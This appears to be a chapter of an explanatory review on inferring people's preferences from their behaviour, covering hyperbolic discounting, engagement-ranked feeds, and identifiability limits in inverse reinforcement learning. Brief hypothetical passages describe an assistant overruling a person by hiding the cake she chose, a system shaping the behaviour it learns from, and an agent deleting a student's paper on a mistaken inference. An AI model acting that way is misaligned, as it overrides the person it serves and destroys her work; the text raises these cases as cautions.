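| Where Alice is | Near branch | Far branch | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
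| At the start | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Two steps along the short route | – | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Three steps along the short route | – | 1.67 | 1.35 |

Alice, who is naive, sets out for the café because it looks best from the start. When she is one step from the far branch, the donut looks better. Beth foresees this temptation, so for her the short route leads to a donut and is worth only 0.33. She takes an 8-step route to the café that avoids the far branch and is worth 0.63. If no such route existed, she would go straight to the near branch for 0.50. If the café's rewards were 4 and 4 instead of 3 and 3, she would correctly predict that she could walk past the donuts, and she would take the short route.

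### Inferring reward, belief, discounting and noise together

The model infers the reward at each restaurant, the person's initial beliefs about which places are open, the discount rate k and the rationality parameter β (which Evans and colleagues write as α). It also infers the person's type, meaning whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. The only evidence is the person's walks, and the model applies Bayes' rule to every combination of these unknowns. The priors are uniform and independent, and the researchers divided each continuous quantity into a grid to keep the number of combinations finite.

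If Alice knows which places are open, her walk has two possible explanations under the model. Either β is very low and she is choosing nearly at random, or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café enough more than the donut shop to have set out for it, but not enough to have resisted the donut. In the invented example, each of the café's two rewards must lie between about 1.9 and 3.7. A walk straight to the café would only have shown that each was above 3.7, so here giving in to temptation reveals more about how much she likes the café than resisting it would.

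Beth's route has a similar explanation, in which she is sophisticated and the café's reward and her discount rate are in balance. If she liked the café much more, the short route would have been safe. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed and she may not know this, she might have been heading for noodles, found the shop shut and gone on to the café. The observer then has to infer a reward and a belief together, as with the food trucks. If Beth was confident the noodle shop was open, her route is most probable when she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, the observer learns nothing from the route about how much she likes them.

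The two explanations suggest different kinds of help. If Beth was avoiding temptation, an assistant that plans her routes should keep her away from the donut shop, even when that takes longer. If she wanted noodles, it should tell her that the noodle shop is closed.

Evans and colleagues also gave the model three walks by the same person. She ends up at the donut shop on two of them, and on the third she takes Beth's long route to the café. Although she chose donuts twice as often, the model puts the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59 because of the long route. Someone who likes donuts best has no reason to take that route, while someone who likes the café best but discounts hyperbolically could have made all three walks. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the long route as a random error. It then has to assume that her choices are quite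 random in general, so its predictions of her later choices are vague.

A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even. It also depends on the prior for β, because random noise in her choices can always explain the long route. When the researchers gave very noisy choices a lower prior probability, the probability that she prefers the café rose above 0.59. The result shows that counting choices can mislead, but three walks are far too few to establish what she likes.

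### How people explain the same walks

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and knew that the walker had accurate information. They then saw either Alice's walk or Beth's and rated the plausibility of four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The explanations came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The other explanations included a wish for variety, a liking for long walks and a simple preference for donuts.

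The second experiment left out the earlier trips, and participants didn't know whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. The noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, and the two donut branches might differ in quality. This time participants wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, and the researchers sorted them into categories. Temptation was no longer the most common explanation; participants more often wrote that the walker didn't know about the closer donut shop, preferred the donuts at the far one, or had found the noodle shop closed.

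The model, too, ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. The temptation explanation fits only a narrow range of rewards, while the others fit many. If the café's two rewards in the invented example could have been anything from 0 to 10, fewer than one in five of the possible values would have led Alice into the far branch. Bayesian inference gives less weight to an explanation that works for so few values. For each walk, the model and the participants agreed on which three of the four explanations were most likely. This is a fairly easy test, since it only requires them to agree on the least likely one.

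In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and judged whether the walker preferred the café or the donut shop. The café got 54 per cent of the answers, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. Evans and colleagues compare this share of answers with the model's 0.59, which is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59 per cent sure of the café and given the likelier answer, all of them would have chosen the café. The margin of error also includes an even split, so the result doesn't establish that most people think the walker prefers the café. It does count against the idea that people judge preferences only by what someone chose most often, since that rule would have produced a clear majority for the donut shop.

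The experiments show that ordinary people come up with the same explanations as the model and find them plausible. As with the food trucks, this agreement doesn't show that the explanations are true. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at reading preferences in simple, familiar situations. Their priorities for further work include more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgement. One such standard would be whether real people later say they were glad of what they chose.

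### When engagement stands in for preference

Social-media feeds present the same problem with real people, on a very large scale. A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time, treats engagement as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a guest's empty bowl. The host could refill a bowl of salad without hesitation, but a guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

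Critics often blame bad feeds on the pursuit of advertising money. Kleinberg and colleagues set that aside and assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. Their model divides the user into two decision makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. After each item, system 1 moves straight on to the next one with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness". Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still has a use for more. While it does, an item is worth v on average, and the time spent on any item could have brought W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the averages for a session are

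benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The user wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, and she loses W on each. Her System 2 decision about whether to visit takes this into account, so she stays away if the total benefit would be negative.

The table applies the formulas to some invented cases, with v = 3 and W = 1.

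| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| Useful for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

From the starting point, the platform can raise the average session from 5 items to 9 in two ways, one of which almost doubles the user's benefit while the other cuts it by 40 per cent. If the platform keeps choosing more moreish content, sessions lengthen until p passes about 0.91, when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is all the platform can change, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. They compare quitting to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users. Like Beth,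 these users stay away from a place where they know they would give in.

More engagement can be good for the user in this model. Content that appeals to impulse may also be more valuable, in which case some moreishness is worth having. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit. Even without temptation, engagement can also be a poor measure of benefit, for instance when a series of long instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

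The argument assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. Evans and colleagues similarly treat the rewards before discounting as the real preferences. Alice might disagree while she is eating the donut. Neither model provides evidence that the reflective self is right, although many people who regret their choices would say it is. Kleinberg and colleagues' model is also purely theoretical, so data would be needed to tell whether real feeds are more like chips or salad.

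### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order. The researchers used the chronological feed as the baseline because it reflects people's decisions about whom to follow.

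For every tweet, participants described the emotions it expressed and those it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological feed in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings in the chronological feed vary.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
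| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users very slightly preferred the engagement algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents (−0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so for political tweets at least, people's usage conflicted with their stated wishes.

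The audit didn't test Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because it measured neither impulsiveness nor regret. The participants also differed from Twitter users as a whole. About 53 per cent were under 35, compared with 33 per cent in a national survey, and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent. They rated about 20 tweets in a row, which may have tired them, whereas normally they could have scrolled past.

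The algorithm also partly shapes the chronological baseline, since people tend to follow accounts they come across in their feeds. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues found evidence of this in a field experiment that assigned 4,965 X users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Nature Asia reports that people with the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activist accounts, and that switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on whom people followed.

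A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X users' values with those expressed in their feeds. The researchers surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a very small positive one for Republicans.

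People's likes and reposts agreed with their values. Their replies agreed much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), perhaps because people reply to posts to argue with them. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This weighting is flawed because, by Bayes' rule, a reply is no evidence that a user wants more posts like the one she replied to if she is as likely to reply to a post she hates as to one she enjoys.

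Epstein and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the explanation some support in response to the study. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of enraging posts in people's feeds. He said X had since given much more weight to replies to friends' posts, which had cut such content roughly tenfold.

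### Whether stated preferences are any better

A platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want. Economists have traditionally been wary of this, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version of their paper, because what people say may not predict what they do and may be influenced by what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who says in a survey that she wants serious news may want it, or she may want to be the sort of person who does. Answering a survey is also behaviour, and an agent needs a forward model of how people answer questions before it can infer anything from their answers.

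The Twitter audit illustrates the difficulty. Milli and colleagues built each person a new feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People who deliberately choose their own feeds may therefore see more of what they already believe.

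Feeds based on what people say they want need not show them more from their own side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostile content fell greatly and people didn't see more from their own side. The researchers also had few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built their own news feeds. These had even less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did, but exposure to opposing political views stayed at a similar level.

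What people say they want also depends on how they are asked. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared two ways of finding out what people want in a feed. People preferred a feed based on an interview to the baseline feed by 48 per cent to 29, and the rest had no preference. When people specified their preferences by hand in a structured form, the split was 33 per cent to 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People filling in a form may not know in advance what to ask for, in which case their stated preferences are wrong even though they are being honest.

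Polls about feeds are just as hard to interpret. Americans say they prefer chronological to algorithmic feeds by 46 per cent to 26, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44 per cent to 38. These users may know best what the algorithm offers, but they may also be the people whose habits it has shaped most, or they may be justifying the time they have already spent.

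Asking people again after they have used a service gives further evidence of their preferences. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt the second kind was a better use of their time and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again. Choice, enjoyment and later satisfaction can therefore favour different recommendations, and an agent that learns from only one of them is assuming that it represents the person's preference.

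Platforms already combine engagement data with survey data. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings, and that this can help retain users. Engagement still dominates, partly because there is much more data on it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the scarce survey data to find out when engagement can be trusted. If changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction, the platform can keep optimising engagement. If they lower satisfaction, it should rely on engagement less.

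A platform could also ask people how much they want to view and compare their answers with how much they do view. In the model, a user who wants 5 items and views 9 has p/(1 − p) = 4, so the content's moreishness, p, is 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this gap, because it is also zero for a user who never opens the app.

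## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Both models of temptation assume what kind of mistake a person makes. In one, she discounts the future hyperbolically, and in the other, an impulsive part of her keeps scrolling. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such assumptions, an agent cannot learn both her preferences and her mistakes from her behaviour, even if it can predict everything she does.

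Suppose a person always takes cake when she could have fruit. She may prefer cake and choose well, prefer fruit and always choose badly, or have no preference and take cake from habit. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, but an assistant ordering her dessert should choose cake if she prefers cake, fruit if she prefers fruit, and whatever is cheapest if she has no preference.

### Planners and rewards

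Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns her reward into a policy π, so p(R) = π, and it includes all her errors and biases. The agent has to work out p and R from π. To give it the best possible chance, they assume that it already knows what she will do in every situation, so it could learn nothing more by watching her.

They then prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner returns the policy whatever reward it receives. A person's policy therefore rules out no reward, not even one under which she hates everything she does. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that could produce the policy from some reward remains possible.

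A planner that ignores the reward is a reasonable model of someone who acts purely from habit. Requiring the planner to respond to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because someone who always picks the worst option responds to her rewards as consistently as someone who always picks the best.

Bayes' rule shows where the missing information would have to come from. The probability of a policy given a reward is an average over planners:

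P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The agent can't calculate this without P(p), the probability it gives each planner before seeing any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Regret measures how much an agent loses by not knowing the reward. It is the value of the best policy under the true reward minus the value of the policy that the agent follows. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a bound on regret in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of the reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it here. For any policy π that the agent might follow,

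largest regret of π under any reward ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy under any reward

In the dessert example, suppose the dessert she likes is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. An assistant that always orders cake has a regret of 0 if she likes cake and 2 if she likes fruit, and 2 is the largest possible regret. An assistant that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 whichever she likes. No other policy guarantees a smaller regret, so the bound is exact here. But the bound covers only the worst case, and an assistant with good reason to think she likes cake will usually do better by ordering it.

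How an agent explains a person's behaviour also affects how much control it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an agent trying to maximise a person's reward gains by overruling her whenever it considers her planner poor. For example, if she chooses cake and the assistant is convinced that she always picks the worse dessert, it would hide the cake. Agents can also change the behaviour they learn from. If a manipulative advertisement leads people to buy a product, a system that treats purchases as preferences will conclude that they like it.

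### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They show that, for any person, three "degenerate" pairs, which correspond to the three explanations of the cake, are close to the simplest possible.

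| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| She wants whatever she does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other |
| She wants to avoid whatever she does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other |
| She has no preferences | Returns her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

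To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the shortest description of a person's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and describing how to run a planner on a reward takes perhaps 100 bits. Any planner and reward that together produce the policy must then take at least 999,900 bits to describe. Otherwise, adding the 100 bits would describe the policy in fewer than 1,000,000. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a short wrapper, which might also take 100 bits. Its total of 1,000,100 bits is within 200 bits of the shortest possible pair.

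Preferring simpler explanations also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. For any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts. The new pair produces the same policy and takes only a few extra instructions to describe. For example, "she likes fruit and chooses badly" is about as simple an explanation as "she likes cake and chooses well".

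Even if the degenerate pairs are about as simple as the true pair, a simplicity prior might still pick out the true pair if it were among the very shortest. Such a prior normally halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of only 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, though they state this as a conjecture.

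Their main reason is that a realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those buyers must include that difference, while the degenerate pairs leave it inside the policy. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so a particular account contains choices that the policy doesn't determine.

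The length of a description also depends on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the two languages and has no upper limit. In a contrived language, the true pair could have the one-character description "0". Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code. Nobody has settled which languages are reasonable, and choosing one because it makes sensible accounts of people short would assume the answer.

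Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules them out, but it still allows mixtures, such as a model of a person who acts purely from habit on weekdays and chooses perfectly at weekends.

### Ambiguities that more evidence can remove

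Ordinary IRL avoids the problem by assuming a planner, but more than one reward can still fit. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the person's preferences unchanged. Shaping moves reward from one step to another. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 gets a reward of 0 for entering a café, 10 for eating cake there and 4 for eating fruit. If Φ is 10 for the café and 0 elsewhere, the new rewards are 9 for entering, 0 for cake and −6 for fruit. Going to the café for cake is still worth 9, and cake is still 6 better than fruit, so she behaves as before.

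When an action has uncertain results, only its average reward affects behaviour. Suppose a lucky dip gives cake half the time and fruit half the time. If cake is worth 10 and fruit nothing, the average is 5, and it stays 5 if the two values are swapped. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a change in rewards that preserves this average S′-redistribution. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by rescaling, shaping and redistribution. An agent can therefore ignore these ambiguities if it will help in the same environment where it learned.

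These ambiguities matter more in a new environment, but seeing the person in several environments can help resolve them. If the lucky dip starts to give cake nine times out of ten, it is worth 9 to a cake lover and 1 to a fruit lover. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Haoyang Cao and colleagues, who combined several environments to narrow down rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If rewards can also depend on the next state, a change in the discount rate can reveal shaping, but a new layout alone can't, because the shaping formula preserves behaviour in every layout.

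| Ambiguity | Example | Do more environments remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Cake is worth 10 and fruit 4, or cake 20 and fruit 8 | No, but it is harmless |
| Redistribution | A lucky dip is worth 5 because of the cake or because of the fruit | Yes, if the odds vary |
| Shaping | She likes the cake, or she likes arriving at the café | Sometimes |
| Planner and reward | She likes cake, or she likes fruit and chooses badly | No |

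Observing a person in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity between planner and reward, because a planner determines how she acts on her reward in every environment. A person who prefers fruit to cake but always chooses the worse option will take cake in every café that offers both, and so will a person who prefers cake and always chooses the better option.

### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

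An assumed planner will never match a real person exactly, so an agent's designer needs to know how much small errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2023) answer this for an agent with unlimited data. A model in which people always choose the best action tolerates no error. With the Boltzmann model, the agent still infers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. Someone who prefers fruit but always takes cake doesn't meet this condition, because they never take the action that is best for them.

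The agent can rank all policies correctly, including suboptimal ones, only if the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula, but it doesn't need the correct β. With unlimited data, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. A wrong β mattered in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments because their agents had limited data.

The discount rate is a more serious problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the agent assumes the wrong discount rate, however small the error, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

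In the café example, suppose the person's discount rate is 0.90 and the agent assumes 0.91. If we add 900 to her reward for entering the café and subtract 1,000 from the reward for everything she can do next, she behaves as before, because 0.90 × 1,000 = 900. But 0.91 × 1,000 = 910, so at the agent's discount rate the change makes the visit worth 10 less, which may make it a bad idea. The agent sees the same behaviour under either reward and so draws the same conclusion, which must be wrong for at least one of the two rewards.

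An agent's mistake about how the world works can also keep it from identifying a person's preferences. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid, where someone who tries to move right may also drift up or down. Two different rewards both make trying to go right worth 1 on average and trying to go left worth −1. On a grid that isn't slippery, one of these rewards favours going right and the other favours going left. An agent that doesn't know the grid was slippery can't tell which reward the person has.

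These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if few people would have such rewards. An example is gaining 900 from walking into a café and losing 1,000 once inside. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such rewards might restore some guarantees, provided the true reward isn't excluded too. In 2023 they expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct optimal policies in most cases.

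Simulations in *Human irrationality* support a less pessimistic view of typical cases. An agent that assumed the right type of irrationality but only roughly the right strength still learned more than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. If the agent assumed the wrong type, though, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

### When knowing the mistake is not enough

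An agent can know exactly how a person errs and still fail to learn what would be best for her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show this for people who discount the future hyperbolically, among others. In their example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

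−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated person doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" person, who sticks to her original plan and exercises.

In an invented alternative, a naive person behaves the same way for different reasons. She likes owning the membership and mildly enjoys the exercise, but suffers badly from sore muscles afterwards.

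| | Original example | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | 2 |
| Reward afterwards | 30 | −6 |
| Value of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Total reward if she exercises, without discounting | 13 | −3 |

The values that guide her choices are the same in both columns, so she buys the membership and goes home in both. Adding Boltzmann noise doesn't separate the two cases, because the choice probabilities depend only on those values. But if her undiscounted total is what counts, an assistant should urge her to exercise in the original example and leave her alone in the alternative.

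Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour in the observed person but has different optimal policies for someone who discounts exponentially, unless the exponential rate matches the observed person's discounting over the first step. Even unlimited data from the same environment can't distinguish the two rewards.

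However, evidence from another environment can help distinguish preferences from mistakes. If the gym sold memberships while it was closed for repairs, only the woman who likes owning a membership would buy one. Restricting the possible rewards also rules out some explanations, as in the temptation model, where only restaurants have rewards.

### Assumptions people already share

People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, even though the planner-reward theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and which behaviour is reasonable. The observers in the food-truck experiment made such an assumption when they expected the student to plan efficiently.

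Most people would doubt that anyone picks the worse dessert every time. If the cake eater sighed and said she wished she'd had the fruit, they would take this as regret. But a planner could also produce the sigh and the words from habit, so, like survey answers, they are evidence about her reward only if the agent assumes that they usually reflect what a person wants.

People share some assumptions that an agent could adopt, but they disagree about others. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions may be enough to show that someone who drops her cake didn't mean to, but they are less likely to settle whether an assistant should hide the cake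 from her.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could supplement evidence about what she does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, but he is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may have the exact opposite reward, wanting to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be calling because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand.

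If an observer could see that Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is good, they would know that she wants the money. If they saw that she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is poor, they would know that she wants him to win. To see either, the observer must know which part of her reasoning represents her chance of winning. In a computer program, a variable's name may indicate this, possibly wrongly, but nobody has such labels for a human brain.

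### Learning how a person errs

An agent could also learn a person's planner from tasks where it already knows what she wants. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An agent that instead attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that he enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the paper so that he can enjoy writing it again.

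Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone isn't enough to separate preferences from mistakes, because someone who always minimises her reward also plans consistently. They therefore also assume either that the agent knows the rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

When the agent knows some of the rewards, it first trains a neural network planner to reproduce the person's behaviour from those rewards. It then keeps the planner fixed and adjusts a guess at each unknown reward until the planner's output matches what the person did. When the agent knows no rewards, it learns the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner close to optimal.

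The simulated people moved around grids. Some discounted hyperbolically, some were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person therefore worked better. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so that loss may now be much smaller.

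Better networks would not remove the need for assumptions. An experimenter could test the cake eater by offering her a choice between £10 and £1. If she takes the £10, and the agent assumes that she wants money, it can conclude that she doesn't always pick the worse option. To apply this result to desserts, the agent must also assume that she chooses them the way she chooses money, though Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Using known rewards therefore replaces one large assumption about her planner with smaller ones that are easier to believe.

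### Mistakes that reveal preferences

If an agent does know the planner, a person's mistakes can help it infer how strong her preferences are. Someone who always chooses perfectly takes cake over fruit every time, whether she prefers it slightly or strongly. Someone who follows Boltzmann choice with β = 1 takes cake 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 more to her than fruit, and 95 per cent of the time if it is worth 3 more.

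*Human irrationality* tested this in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. The agent had to identify a person's reward from 64 possibilities, and was given an exact model of how she made decisions. Each type of irrationality came in several strengths. Given enough data, the agent learned more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one at one or more strengths of every type except a distorted sense of gains and losses. It learned most from a person who was too optimistic about outcomes.

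The paper also gives an example from driving. Because of the traffic ahead, a rational driver behaves the same way whether she prefers a high or a low speed. A short-sighted driver who prefers high speed starts to overtake, because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see that it won't help. An observer can infer her preference from this mistake, whereas a rational driver's behaviour wouldn't show which speed she prefers.

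This shows that irrational behaviour can still reveal preferences. It doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because the agent started with the right planner. The benefit also depends on the kind and degree of error, and someone who chooses completely at random reveals nothing about their preferences.

### What behaviour can still establish

Behaviour can rule out some predictions even when it doesn't single out one explanation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an AI system's behaviour rules out. They assume that the observer knows the AI's goal, that the AI always takes the action it believes is best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its original environment. The observer doesn't know the AI's beliefs about causes, which affect what it will do in other environments.

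In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In its original environment, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. B works for all of these patients and A works for half. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nothing changes for the original 40 per cent, who give B an advantage of 20 percentage points in the overall success rate. The records don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond with good blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about their response. It may therefore expect B's overall advantage to be anywhere from −40 to +80 points, so the observer can't predict its choice.

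If 80 per cent of patients had started with good blood pressure and the success rates had been the same, the range would be 20 to 60 points, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. Past behaviour is a better guide to an AI's choices in a new environment if the new conditions were already common in the old one. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an AI considers its own decisions fair or harmful.

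For people, the disputed assumptions are those about goals and optimal choice. An agent can still use the same approach by listing the planner-reward pairs that fit its normative assumptions and avoiding any action that is clearly worse than another under all of them. If the cake eater might prefer either dessert but certainly dislikes olives, the agent can leave olives off the order without knowing which dessert they prefer.

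Some tasks also don't require knowing a person's true reward. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The model has 360 million parameters and weighs factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A model learned from past trips is enough for a driver who wants a route like the ones people already take, but not for one who takes the motorway from habit and would enjoy the coast road more.

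## Limits of perception and memory in movement and menu search

We can't tell how well a person chooses from her choice of dessert, and no instrument measures it. Other limits on behaviour, such as the sharpness of her eyes and the fraction of a second she takes to look at a menu item, are easier to measure. Researchers can put these limits into a model as numbers, estimate them from people's behaviour and sometimes check the estimates against a separate measurement. They have done this for simple movements, which are limited by noisy senses and muscles, and for menu search, which is limited by narrow vision and imperfect memory.

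### The person's inference and the researcher's

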